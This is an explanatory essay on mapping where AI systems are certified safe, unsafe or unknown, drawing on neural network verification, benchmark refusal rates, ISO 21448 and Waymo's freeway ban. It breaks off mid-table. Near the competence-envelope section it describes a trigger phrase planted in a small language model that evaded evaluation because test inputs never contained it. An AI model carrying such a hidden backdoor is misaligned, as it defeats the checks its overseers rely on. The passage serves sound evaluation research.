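# Reporting Where an AI System Is Safe Rather Than Whether It Is Safe

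## What a pass or fail verdict leaves out

A safety evaluation assesses whether a system, such as a robot, an aircraft controller or a chatbot, meets a stated safety requirement. Many evaluations end in a verdict, a single pass or fail judgement on the whole system. Evaluators can instead produce a region report, in which they divide the range of situations the system could face into parts and label each part certified safe, certified unsafe or unknown.

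Engineers are familiar with the idea that safety depends on the situation. Under the definition used by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), quoted in Enterprise AI World's *AI Risk Management Frameworks Overview*, a safe AI system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment "under defined conditions". For self-driving vehicles, those conditions are called the operational design domain (ODD) and include road layout, speed limits and weather. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) call this kind of work "downstream" safety. They contrast it with research on the most advanced general-purpose models, where the usual questions go beyond any specific application, such as whether the model could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb.

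### A robot on a floor plan

Suppose a company wants to run a delivery robot in a warehouse 100 metres long and 50 metres wide. The system under evaluation is the whole robot, including its cameras, its brakes and the neural network that steers it. The safety property is the precise condition that the system's behaviour must meet. In this example, the robot must stop at least half a metre short of anyone who steps into its path. "The robot drives carefully" is too imprecise to be a safety property, because two observers of the same trial could disagree about whether it did.

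The input space is the set of all inputs the system could receive, described by measurable variables. For the robot, these variables would include its position, its speed, the weight of its load and the distance to the nearest person. If the evaluators hold every variable except position at its worst value, the input space shrinks to the floor plan. They divide it into a grid of 5,000 cells of one square metre each. A cell is one piece of a space divided up for evaluation.

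The deployment space is wider and covers all the conditions under which someone could use the system. The floor may be wet, visitors may wander in, and a shift manager may have permission to raise the speed limit. For a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, the deployment space includes the users, their languages, the tools the model can operate and the safeguards around it. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor deny that safety belongs to the model at all. They compare building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can use for bad things. Cullen O'Keefe's reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), takes the more moderate view that some protective measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the surrounding system or its use. On either view, a label on the floor plan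 holds only for the conditions under which the evaluators established it, so a cell that is safe when the floor is dry may be unsafe when it is wet.

Evaluators certify a region as safe when they have shown that the system meets the property throughout it, or fails there no more often than a stated rate. They can show this by proof or by a statistical bound at a stated confidence. They certify a region as unsafe when they have shown that the system violates the property there, and their report must say whether it does so throughout the region, at a measured rate, or at one or more points. Every other region is unknown, which may be because nobody examined it or because the evaluators' method could not decide.

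### Why one failure settles the verdict

To call the robot safe without qualification is to make a claim about every point of the input space. Write X for the input space and φ(x) for "the system meets the safety property at point x". The claim is then

∀x ∈ X: φ(x)

and its negation is ∃x ∈ X: ¬φ(x), meaning that the system violates the property at one point or more. A single counterexample therefore refutes the claim, and any further counterexamples leave the verdict as it was. A robot that fails in 5 of the 5,000 cells, or 0.1% of the floor, is "unsafe". So is a robot that fails in 2,000 cells, or 40%. The two possible verdicts are very unequal in this respect: from "safe" the warehouse manager can colour in the entire map, and from "unsafe", with its counterexample, only one point.

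Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, measured how much systems with the same verdict can differ. They used formal verification tools, programs that either prove that a neural network meets a property on all inputs or return a counterexample. Three of their small test networks, each with two inputs, violated the same property, so all three were "unsafe". The researchers then ran verification on smaller and smaller pieces of the input space until each piece was entirely safe or entirely unsafe, and added up the unsafe ones. The networks failed on 21%, 55% and 68% of the space.

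Marzari and colleagues also examined ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system made up of 45 neural networks and a standard test in the field. Of these networks, 34 violate a property that covers intruding aircraft that are far away and much slower. For five of the 34, they estimated the share of the input space that fails. The upper limits ranged from 3.4% to 5.2%, each with at least 99% confidence.

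But the share of the space where a system fails equals its probability of failure only if every input is equally likely. If the five square metres where the robot fails lie in front of the loading-bay door, it may cross them on every trip.

### Unsafe everywhere, or unsafe somewhere

Calling a region "unsafe" is ambiguous, because it can mean that every point in the region fails or only that some do. In *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models*, Junges, Ábrahám and colleagues (2019) study reliability models in which some quantities, such as a component's failure rate, are unknown, and look for the values at which the whole system meets its requirement. They call a region of values accepting if every point in it meets the requirement, rejecting if every point fails, and inconsistent if it contains points of both kinds. If a check shows that not all points pass, the region could be either rejecting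 or inconsistent. Finding out which takes a second check, with the requirement negated.

Suppose one trial fails in a block of 100 cells beside the cold store. If the robot fails everywhere in the block, the warehouse manager should fence off the whole block. If it fails only behind one pillar that hides people from the camera, the evaluators can divide the block into smaller pieces and approve most of them.

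Junges and colleagues divide their space into rectangles of passing or failing values, but the border between the two is usually a curve, and rectangles would have to become infinitely small to follow it exactly. In their worked example, two biased coins imitate a die, and the requirement is that a "two" comes up with a probability of at least 3/20. Accepting and rejecting rectangles together cover 95% of the possible coin biases, which leaves a strip where the result is unknown.

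### Proof and statistical bound

A proof covers every point of a region, including all the points that nobody tried. No amount of testing can do that when the variables are continuous, because the region then contains infinitely many points. Proofs are expensive, however, and evaluators often settle for a statistical bound. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, rely on a result that the statistician Wilks published in 1942, and the reasoning behind it is short. Suppose that evaluators test n points, drawn at random from a region, and the system passes at every one. If the system met the property on less than a fraction R of the region, the chance of n passes in a row would be below Rⁿ. The evaluators can therefore state, with confidence

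α = 1 − Rⁿ,

that at least a fraction R of the region is safe. For R = 99.9% and α = 99%, they need 4,603 tests without a failure.

If the robot passes 4,603 such tests at random spots in the long aisles, which cover 3,000 square metres, the bound still allows for three square metres of floor, in unknown places, where it fails. About one in a hundred regions that fail slightly too often would also pass by luck. The bound also assumes that the cases met in use resemble the evaluators' random draw, so it offers little protection against someone who looks for the bad spot.

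Proofs have a different weakness, because they apply only to the mathematical description that the evaluators started from. If the robot's brakes wear down, it can run into people even though the proof is still valid. "Certified safe" can therefore rest on two different kinds of evidence, and readers of the map need to know which kind supports each label.

### How benchmarks report the safety of language models

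People mostly evaluate language models with benchmarks, which are shared sets of test cases with a scoring rule. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks by hand, recording which risks each one addresses, how it quantifies them, and how it connects its scores to harm in the world. In 166 of them (79%), the main or only result is a binary pass/fail rate: a scorer marks each response as pass or fail, and the benchmark's makers report the share of passes or failures.

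A rate is more informative than a verdict, since it separates 0.1% from 40%, but it doesn't show where the failures lie. Yu and colleagues also object that a rate omits how severe the failures are, and that benchmark makers often present a frequency measured on their own prompts as if it were the probability of unsafe behaviour in use. Only 72 of the benchmarks (34%) come with an explicit statement of the risks they do not cover, so the "unknown" part of the map is missing for most of them. In 68%, the tests consist of single exchanges, whereas real conversations run longer. The reviewers ask readers to treat these counts as indicative trends because people did the coding.

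They make ten recommendations. Benchmark makers should document their blind spots and their assumptions about deployment, search for new kinds of failure as well as familiar ones, justify their severity scales, and quantify uncertainty. They should also record exact model versions and settings, and consult the communities that the harms affect. One recommendation comes with a formula. To estimate how often users would meet a harmful response, multiply the share of harmful requests that the model does not refuse by the share of such requests in real traffic:

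estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

Yu and colleagues apply it to Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. The refusal rates come from a benchmark called AIR 2024, and the prevalences from WildChat, a collection of about a million real user queries.

| Type of request | Refusal rate | Share of real queries | Estimated harmful responses per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
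| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 120 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 1,150 |

(The review's main table swaps the refusal rates and results for violence with those for sexual content; its appendix has the results right.) The estimated frequencies differ by a factor of about a thousand, even though the refusal rates all look respectable. These estimates are rough because WildChat's users don't represent everyone who talks to a chatbot. A rare response about self-harm may also do more damage than many common ones of another type.

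The reviewers also built a small benchmark for one part of the deployment space, US teenagers who ask chatbots about mental health. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each fell below the reviewers' standard for a good response in 12.5% of cases. The estimated burden of potential harm was still about 14 times as large for GPT-5.6 Sol, because many more teenagers use ChatGPT. Yu and colleagues cite Dobbe's objection to this style of calculation, which is that AI systems fail through complex interactions between people and technology that probabilities of component failure capture badly. They answer that nuclear and aviation engineers face the same difficulty and use such estimates as rough aids to a decision.

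### The case for regions

The case for reporting regions is mostly practical. A buyer choosing between two "unsafe" networks can pick the one that fails on less of the space, or in places that matter less. Developers can add the failing inputs to the training data. An operator can deploy the system in a limited way, for example by running the robot in the aisles and blocking any movement towards the loading bay. Marzari and colleagues list all these uses for counting or enumerating violations. Their own results show that the first use can be difficult, because the estimated ranges for the five ACAS Xu networks overlap, and even several hours of computation per network did not establish which was the safest.

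In *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* (2023), David Manheim makes an argument of principle, using a metal rod as an example. Engineers rate a rod for a certain load, time and temperature range, and they can test each of these. The rod may be acceptable in one temperature range but not in another. Manheim writes that language models have nothing like this specification, and that people who call a model safe have often not said what would count as unsafe. He concludes that a model is unsafe if its developer releases it without a clear indication of what people can safely use it for, verification against a relevant standard, and an instruction not to use it elsewhere.

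Several readers objected. One pointed out that a rod is just as strong whether or not anyone has written a standard for it. Another observed that people can talk sensibly about when a grizzly bear is safe, though no standard exists for bears. A third argued that adversarial testing is useful even without a standard, because if testers try hard to make a model do something dangerous and fail, that is some evidence that it is difficult. Manheim agreed that some things are safe despite our ignorance, and offered a weaker version of his title, that nobody can claim a system is safe in some respect without being able to say what would count as unsafe in that respect. This weaker claim is hard to deny. The original amounts to a rule that where a system's safety is unknown, it should be treated as unsafe until the developer has shown otherwise.

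### The case for a verdict

Someone has to decide whether the robot starts work on Monday. Even Manheim's rod either passes or fails, though for a given application. A manager who receives 5,000 coloured squares needs a rule for turning them into a yes or no. If the evaluators do not supply one, the manager will make one up, possibly under pressure to open on time.

Verdicts are also easier to enforce. An inspector can check in a minute whether a machine has a certificate, but checking that it stays inside its certified region requires watching it work. Reaching a verdict takes less computation too. Deciding whether a network has any violation is already a hard computational problem (NP-complete), and Marzari and colleagues proved that counting the violations belongs to a class that computer scientists believe to be harder still. Their exact count did not finish within 24 hours on networks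 with only five inputs.

The size of the unsafe region may hardly matter when an opponent can choose the input. A person who wants a chatbot's help with a weapon looks for a prompt that works, rather than drawing prompts at random, and shares it with others. A chatbot that fails on 0.1% of prompts may then be as useful to them as one that fails on 40%.

Finally, a maker can use a map to excuse a bad system. The maker usually has a say in which space the evaluators divide up, and can raise the certified percentage by adding areas where the robot is unlikely to hurt anyone, such as a large empty yard where nobody walks. The map also shifts responsibility from the maker to the operator, who must keep the robot inside the certified cells. After an accident, the maker can say that it happened in a cell marked "unknown".

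## Choosing the space and dividing it

To make a region report, evaluators first choose the variables that describe the conditions of use and decide how finely to divide each one. For the warehouse robot, position on the floor was an obvious choice. A car or a chatbot offers far more candidates, and evaluators who leave out a variable that matters will mix safe and unsafe cases in the same cell.

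### The operational design domain in driving

In automated driving, the chosen conditions form the operational design domain. Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer (2023), in *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, quote the definition in the international standard ISO 21448 as the "specific conditions under which a given driving automation system is designed to function". The domain sets the limits of the space to be assessed. Because it is defined by what the manufacturer intends, it can include roads where the car is unsafe.

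Engineers describe what can happen inside the domain as scenarios, and Birkemeyer and colleagues sort the contents of a scenario into five levels:

1. the course and surface of the road
2. its equipment, such as lane markings, signs and traffic lights
3. temporary changes to the road or its equipment, such as construction sites and closures
4. moving things, such as vehicles, pedestrians and animals
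5. the weather

A scenario can give ranges instead of exact numbers. For example, "a car drives through a city at 20 to 60 km/h while a pedestrian crosses at 2 to 6 km/h" covers a block of the space. To run a test, someone has to pick one speed for the car and one for the pedestrian.

### The four classes of ISO 21448

ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with hazards that arise although no component has broken, for instance because a sensor performs poorly in fog. It classifies scenarios by whether they are known and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, number the four classes as follows:

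| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

The aim is to reduce the risk in Areas 2 and 3. When a road trial or simulation reveals an unforeseen dangerous scenario, that scenario moves from Area 3 to Area 2. Engineers then modify the system, perhaps by adding a sensor, and if the new version passes, the scenario moves to Area 1. They can also narrow the ODD to exclude the scenario, but then they must test whether the car detects the boundary. Unforeseen scenarios that prove harmless move from Area 4 to Area 1. This leaves fewer scenarios unknown but doesn't make the car any safer.

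"Unknown" has a narrower meaning in ISO 21448 than on the warehouse floor plan. In the standard, it covers only scenarios that nobody has listed, which therefore have no cell, whereas a square metre that the evaluators have drawn but not tested counts as unknown in a region report. Birkemeyer and colleagues add that the unknown scenarios may differ between manufacturers and testing bodies, because each may have its own database of known scenarios.

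The standard requires the chance of meeting an unknown hazardous scenario to be "sufficiently small". It gives no method for measuring how many hazardous scenarios exist or how often they occur, but it suggests 16 ways of evaluating the remaining risk. Driving in ordinary traffic samples the unlisted scenarios, but slowly. To show with 99% confidence that some kind of failure happens less than once in a million miles, a company needs about 4.6 million miles without one, and a change to the software may invalidate the count.

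Generating scenarios by computer is faster, but it produces only what the generator contains. Birkemeyer and colleagues reviewed 159 articles on the subject. None of the automated methods covered everything that a real domain probably includes, and the missing items were ordinary: gravel, yellow lane markings, a broken bulb in a traffic light, motorbikes, snow. On average, the methods had the lowest coverage of temporary changes, such as construction sites and road closures.

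### Waymo on California's freeways

On 5 November 2026, three driverless cars from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo in San Francisco tried to get past Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Highway 280. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company's driverless cars from all freeways in the state. According to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), the DMV found an "imminent hazard to public safety" and will keep the restriction until Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action. Waymo replied that the Route 101 incidents involved no injuries or collisions. It also paused its freeway service in other states, but continued to drive as normal on California's city streets.

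Waymo had known about the hazard since May at the latest, when it suspended freeway rides after several cars drove into closed sections. This put the scenario in Area 2 of ISO 21448, which covers known hazardous scenarios. Waymo later resumed the rides, telling Engadget it had "identified an area of improvement" around construction zones (*Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*). By resuming, it in effect judged the remaining risk acceptable. The DMV disagreed in November, pointing out that the incursions had recurred despite corrective actions and restrictions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

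A domain defined by place and road type leaves out the variable that mattered here, which is whether the road is currently open. A stretch of Route 101 has the same position and road type whether or not a crew is working on it. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* to a state regulator describes an expansion of its ODD by naming more parts of California, including San Diego and Sacramento, and Waymo drew the Northern California domain as a shaded map. Place is convenient because a car can look up its position at any time.

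The DMV also defined its restriction by road type. It covers many miles of open freeway where nothing had gone wrong, and it leaves out construction sites on city streets, where lower speeds give cars and workers more time to react. A narrower order not to drive into closures would have been useless because the cars had already failed to avoid them, whereas an inspector can easily check whether a Waymo is on a freeway.

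In September 2026, Waymo announced that over 271 million driverless miles its cars had been in 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have been, an overall reduction of 82% (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). These figures imply about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers. Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) cautions that the result depends on the method. An independent study also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often, with 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026).

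Such an average is useful to a city deciding whether to admit robotaxis, but it weights each condition by the miles driven in it, so a rare condition hardly affects it. If one mile in 10,000 ran through a freeway closure, and the cars there caused injuries at 100 times the average human rate, the 82% reduction would shrink only to 81%. A count of injury crashes also leaves out a car that speeds past road workers without hitting anyone.

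### How the number of cells grows

Waymo's evaluators could add a variable for construction, and others for police activity, darkness, rain and so on. Each addition multiplies the number of cells. With d variables cut into k levels each, the number is

N = kᵈ

| Variables | 2 levels each | 5 levels each | 10 levels each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 125 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 32 | 3,125 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 9,765,625 | 10,000,000,000 |

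Even a modest description of driving, with ten variables at five levels each, has 9,765,625 cells. Establishing the statistical bound from the warehouse example in every cell would take 4,603 passes per cell, or about 45 billion tests in total. Waymo's 271 million miles, spread evenly, would come to less than 28 miles per cell. In practice, most of those miles fall in a few common cells, and many cells get none.

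Evaluators can reduce the number of combinations by deleting those that never occur, or by dividing a variable finely only where the system's behaviour changes. For the warehouse robot, a boundary at the speed where its stopping distance begins to exceed its camera's range is better than one at a round number.

Another option is to test every combination of a few settings rather than every combination of all of them. Ten variables at five levels have 1,125 different pairs of settings, and because every test contains 45 pairs, a few dozen well-chosen tests can include them all. This is a good way to find failures, but it doesn't show that the untested cells are safe. Tests that include every pair may still miss a danger that arises only on a freeway, at night and in a closure, because it involves three settings.

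### Domains for general-purpose AI

People use general-purpose models for almost anything, so their developers have no obvious domain to start from. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that this makes evaluating their safety "intractable", because the applications, and with them the risks, are too numerous. She compares the situation with aviation, where authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no procedure for a "generic" vehicle. She proposes that developers and auditors write an ODD for AI systems too, using five categories:

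- **Application:** the field of use, with 17 examples that range from human health to marketing.
- **Users and agents:** everyone with a role, including end users, the people whom the data describe, and any person who is supposed to check the output.
- **Vector:** the part of the system through which harm could arise, such as the training data, the model or the interface.
- **Protected characteristics:** age, disability, language, religion and others.
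- **Assets:** what the organisation could lose, such as data, money or computing power.

Anyone who deploys a model in several fields would assess the risks in each field separately. Even so, taking one of Khlaaf's entries from each category gives roughly 100,000 combinations. She offers the list to help people find hazards, and leaves others to estimate how likely those hazards are. A hospital could use it to notice that nobody had considered patients who speak another language. But the categories have no units and most have no order, so the hospital could not use them to measure how far a new case is from the ones it has tested.

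Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose an ODD for language model agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan and then act through tools or machines. They write W for all the states of the world that the agent could reach, and define the ODD as a certified subset of W. Five kinds of variable describe a state:

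- physical, such as the layout of a building and the obstacles in it
- perceptual, such as visibility and which sensors work
- contextual, such as the time of day and who is present
- governance, such as who may authorise what
- social, such as privacy rules

Bensalem and colleagues give the example of a care-home robot that a caregiver has asked to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18. A clinical procedure is under way in Room 15, so the system blocks that visit. The corridor to Room 12 is dim but still within the domain, provided the robot drives slowly. The check gives a yes or no for each situation, and a second mechanism sets the agent's level of autonomy inside the domain, the actions and tools it may use, and how long it may continue before a checkpoint. This is a position paper, and they have not built the system. They acknowledge that nobody yet has a sound way to estimate the probabilities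 their guarantees need.

### Variables that someone can observe in use

Much of Bensalem and colleagues' argument is about timing. Before the agent observes its surroundings, the system can check the request, the user's role and the rules. Once it has sensor readings, it can check whether the situation belongs to the domain. It can check speeds, forces and distances only while the agent is moving. No single check can cover all three stages, because the facts each one needs become available at different times.

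This suggests that evaluators should ask, for every proposed variable, who will know its value when the system has to decide, and how. A chatbot's operator knows which tools and permissions it has granted, and the chatbot can usually recognise the language of a message. But the chatbot cannot observe what the user intends, and it rarely learns the user's age or health, both of which are on Khlaaf's list. Such variables can still be worth testing, because a developer who learns that a chatbot gives worse advice to teenagers can retrain it. But an operator that cannot tell which users are teenagers cannot restrict the chatbot to the cells where it is safe.

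An observable variable can also be wrong. Bensalem and colleagues' check works from an estimate of the world's state, and if the estimate is mistaken, so is the yes or no. Waymo's cars could have had a flawless rule about construction closures and broken it anyway because they took a closed lane for an open one. Evaluators can respond by choosing a cruder variable that the system measures reliably, such as road type, and accepting that they will exclude many safe cases. They can also look for a second source, such as a register of planned closures, which is only as good as the road crews' habit of updating it. (How a system detects at run time that it has left its domain is a separate problem.)

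### The competence envelope

Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, keep the number of variables down by measuring the stress on a system instead of describing its surroundings. They use four axes:

- drift, meaning how far the incoming data have moved from the data used for calibration
- scarcity of training data
- contamination by errors or attackers
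- degraded resources, such as a compressed model or a failing sensor

Each possible combination of stresses is a point ω in a space Ω. The competence envelope is the region of that space where two measures both reach a minimum:

C = {ω ∈ Ω : R(ω) ≥ r₀ and F(ω) ≥ f₀}

R is the reliability of the predictions, and F is the fidelity of the explanations, roughly how faithfully and stably they reflect what the model relies on. Shakhovska and colleagues prove that if the predictions are valid under normal conditions and both measures change continuously, the envelope always contains the normal operating condition and some neighbourhood around it. This is not very surprising, because a system that works with room to spare will also work when conditions differ very slightly. The result does not show how large the region is. If both measures only get worse as stress increases, the region also has no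 gaps along any line outward from the normal condition, and it ends in each direction where either measure first fails.

The researchers also write that the boundary behaves like a transition one can locate "rather than a gradual fade", although they leave the question of how sharp it is to experiment. In their main experiment, they trained a classifier on Telegram messages from January 2026 about the war in Ukraine to predict which ones people would forward most. They measured reliability by having the classifier give a set of possible answers and recording how often the set contained the right one, with a target of 90%. The rate fell from 93% in January to 82% by May as the news changed. In a second experiment, on Reddit posts about the climate, the rate fell from 94% in 2019 to 85% in 2023.

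Both declines look gradual. The researchers set the edge of the envelope by choosing a cut-off of 88%, and small changes to that cut-off matter. In February the Telegram classifier reached 89%, which is inside the envelope but below the 90% target. Elsewhere in the paper, they withhold its certificate because it missed that target. An evaluator who draws a boundary like this should therefore publish the measurements as well as the boundary.

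Shakhovska and colleagues tested whether scarce data and corrupted labels together cause more errors than the sum of their separate effects. They found no clear sign of extra errors in two sets of social media posts and one set of clinical data. If the effects of variables generally added up like this, evaluators could measure each variable separately, and ten variables at five levels would require 41 measurements instead of one for each of 9,765,625 cells. But the finding covers only one pair of stresses in three datasets. The effects of speed and road works probably do not simply add up, since a closure is much more dangerous at 65 miles per hour than at 20.

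The paper's central theorem concerns a variable that stays constant throughout an evaluation. Shakhovska and colleagues constructed two models that differ only in how they respond to one input, which was set to zero in every test. Every measure based on the models' predictions was therefore identical. When the input became active, the first model kept an accuracy of 82% and the second dropped to 41%. A secret trigger phrase planted by an attacker is one example of such an input, and a road closure is another if the test programme contains only open roads.

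The researchers conclude that evaluators must also examine how a model reaches its answers. Their own experiment with a small language model shows that this can still miss problems. During training, they planted a trigger phrase that worked almost every time, but neither the prediction measures nor the examination of explanations revealed it, because the inputs used for checking never contained the phrase.

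### Free text has no natural coordinates

A robot's position and speed are measured in physical units, so evaluators can say that two cases are close together and that a third lies between them. Messages to a chatbot have no comparable measure. "How do I kill a Python process?" and "How do I kill a python?" are nearly the same string, but one is about software and the other about a snake. Two requests for the same dangerous recipe may not share a single word. Dividing the space of texts into cells seems pointless if the texts in a cell are unrelated.

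Researchers can assign coordinates to text. For the Telegram experiment, Shakhovska and colleagues turned each message into 6,000 numbers based on short sequences of letters. Splitting each number into only two levels would create so many cells that their count would have more than 1,800 digits. They avoided this by summarizing all the changes in a single drift score, based on how easily a second classifier could tell new messages from old ones. An operator can compute the score during use because it doesn't require knowing the right answers. However, it shows only that the messages have changed, so the operator still has to find out how.

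Bensalem and colleagues concede that the objection is largely unanswered. Their guarantees should weaken gradually as conditions move away from the certified ones. This requires a measure of distance, and they write that no adequate one exists for the meanings that language models handle. Existing methods can certify that a model tolerates a certain amount of random change to its input, but such changes may leave the meaning intact while a much smaller edit reverses it.

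Evaluators usually avoid the problem by dividing up the circumstances of a text instead of the text itself, using categories such as the user's role, the language, the topic, the tools available or the difficulty of the task. They can define a cell such as "pharmacists asking about dosages in Spanish, with no access to patient records". The cell still contains countless possible messages, and its measured failure rate depends on which ones the evaluator tried.

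## Proving regions of a neural network's input space safe

When a system's inputs are a few measured quantities, such as distances and speeds, evaluators can sometimes use formal verification tools to prove that an entire region of inputs is safe, including inputs they never tested. These tools mostly give yes-or-no results, but researchers have begun to extend them to produce maps of where a system is safe.

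### The verification query

A standard query consists of a trained network N, a condition P on its inputs and a condition Q on its outputs. P usually describes a box, meaning a range for each input, and Q describes behaviour that must not occur. The tool looks for an input that satisfies both:

∃x: P(x) ∧ Q(N(x))

For the warehouse robot, P might be "a person is two to four metres ahead and the robot is moving at one to two metres per second", and Q might be "the network does not choose to brake". If the tool proves that no input satisfying P leads to an output satisfying Q, the evaluators can certify the whole box as safe. The query covers only a single decision, so the proof does not establish where a series of decisions would take the robot.

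Many networks alternate weighted sums with a function called ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Suppose the tool has established that the number h entering a ReLU lies between l and u everywhere in the box. If l is positive, the output is simply h, and if u is negative, the output is always zero. If l is negative and u positive, the function has a kink inside the box, and the tool encloses it between two straight lines. Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks*, give the lines as

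αh ≤ ReLU(h) ≤ u(h − l)/(u − l),

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. The tool carries these bounds through the network to the output. If even the worst value they allow meets the safety property, every point in the box does.

These bounds are loose at each kink. With l = −1 and u = 3, the upper line gives 0.75 at h = 0, where the true output is zero. The slack adds up over many layers, and the final bounds may include forbidden outputs that the network never produces, in which case the result is unknown. Tools then split the box, or treat the two sides of a kink as separate cases, and try again on each part. This tightens the bounds, but a network with n kinks has up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases. *Out of the Shadows* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2025) reduces the work by discarding inputs already proved safe and splitting only what remains. The worst case is still exponential, because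 the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks.

Verifiers for ordinary software have long reported the same three results: safe, unsafe and unknown. They also have size limits. *Klever* (Zakharov, Novikov and Shchepetkov, 2023) describes a system that divides large programs into fragments and verifies each separately. The Linux kernel, with 27 million lines of code, has about 5,000 components suitable for this approach. Engineers have to supply a model of the software surrounding each fragment, and a poor model leads to missed faults and false alarms.

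The scoring rules of VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, favor answering "unknown" over guessing. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, a tool gains 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, gains nothing for "unknown" and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. Guessing therefore raises a tool's expected score only if its guesses are right more than 93.75% of the time.

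### From one answer to a map

The query determines whether the set of violating inputs is empty. Counting, which Marzari and colleagues used to compare "unsafe" networks, measures how large the set is. Enumeration lists the regions that are safe or unsafe. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) reviews tools for networks that control robots and other agents. It recommends that engineers search for counterexamples when they are debugging a particular failure, and use enumeration when they need to know where the failures lie and how much of the space they occupy.

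Enumeration is at least as hard as counting, since anyone with a list of separate safe boxes can add up their volumes. It is therefore #P-hard. The class #P consists of problems that involve counting solutions, rather than deciding whether one exists, as in NP. A fast method for a #P-hard problem would yield a fast method for every problem in #P, and few computer scientists expect one to exist. Marzari and colleagues add that, unless P = NP, no fast deterministic method can guarantee an approximation within even a constant factor of the true volume.

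Exact enumeration is possible for very small networks, using the same repeated splitting as exact counting. This took three to four hours on networks with two inputs and 64 hidden units. Getting a faster result means accepting either a small chance of error or an incomplete map.

### How ε-ProVe labels the boxes

Marzari and colleagues accept a small chance of error. Their method, ε-ProVe, replaces the proof for each box with random sampling:

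1. Add one output, y*, to the network, so that y* is zero or more exactly when the safety property holds. If the network's second output must exceed its first, for instance, y* is the second minus the first.
2. Begin with the whole space as one unknown box.
3. Take an unknown box, draw n random points from it, run the network on them, and record the lowest and highest values of y*.
4. If the lowest value is zero or more, label the box safe. If the highest value is negative, label it unsafe. Otherwise, cut the box in two and put both parts back among the unknown boxes.
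5. Stop when no unknown boxes are left, or when the remaining ones have shrunk to a chosen size ε. Those boxes remain unknown.

Conventional verifiers' proofs hold because they overestimate the range of a network's outputs. ε-ProVe uses the lowest of n samples as the minimum, and the true minimum is probably a little lower, so it underestimates the range. However, it only needs to run the network, while a conventional verifier needs the network's weights. Only the sign of y* affects the labels, so an evaluator who sees only passes and failures could follow the same steps.

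The rule for choosing cuts greatly affects how many safe boxes the map contains and how long it takes to produce. The researchers compared five rules on one network from ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance system. The best rule, which chooses the cut that most cleanly separates passing from failing samples, produced 2,462 safe boxes in 27 seconds. A rule that chose the variable at random and cut at the median of the passing samples produced 22,853 boxes and took more than four minutes. A long list of safe boxes may therefore result from a poor cutting rule rather than a complicated network.

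### How many samples a box needs

The label "safe" rests on Wilks's bound, α = 1 − Rⁿ, where R is now the least fraction of the box that is safe. Solving for n gives

n = ln(1 − α) / ln(R).

For R = 99.5% and α = 99.9%, this is 6.908/0.005013, or 1,379 samples after rounding up.

A map contains many boxes, and each additional one is another opportunity for a bad box to pass by luck. If all m labels are to hold together with confidence α, each box needs

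n = ln(1 − α^(1/m)) / ln(R)

samples. For 10,000 boxes this comes to about 3,220, which is only 2.3 times as many as for one box, because every further sample lowers a bad box's chance of passing. The whole map would need about 32 million runs of the network, which is manageable for a network that takes microseconds to run and expensive for one that takes seconds.

Marzari and colleagues use 3,500 samples per box and set m to the number of boxes that receive a label. Strictly, m should be the number of boxes tested, because a bad box (one that falls short of R = 99.5%) could have passed even if it happened to fail. The difference is small, since a bad box has at most a 1 in 42 million chance of passing on all 3,500 samples. The experiments allow at most 18 successive cuts, which produce at most 524,287 boxes, so the confidence stays above 98% even if every box is bad.

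### Results on small networks, robots and aircraft

The researchers tested ε-ProVe on networks with two inputs, on networks that steer a robot without a map, and on ACAS Xu. The robot networks have 22 inputs and choose among five actions. The safety property for these networks is that they don't choose an unsafe action in a dangerous situation, such as when an obstacle is straight ahead. The researchers calculated the true share of safe inputs by exact enumeration for the smallest networks and estimated it from a million random points for the others.

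| Network | Inputs | Safe boxes | Certified volume | Reference value | Time for ε-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
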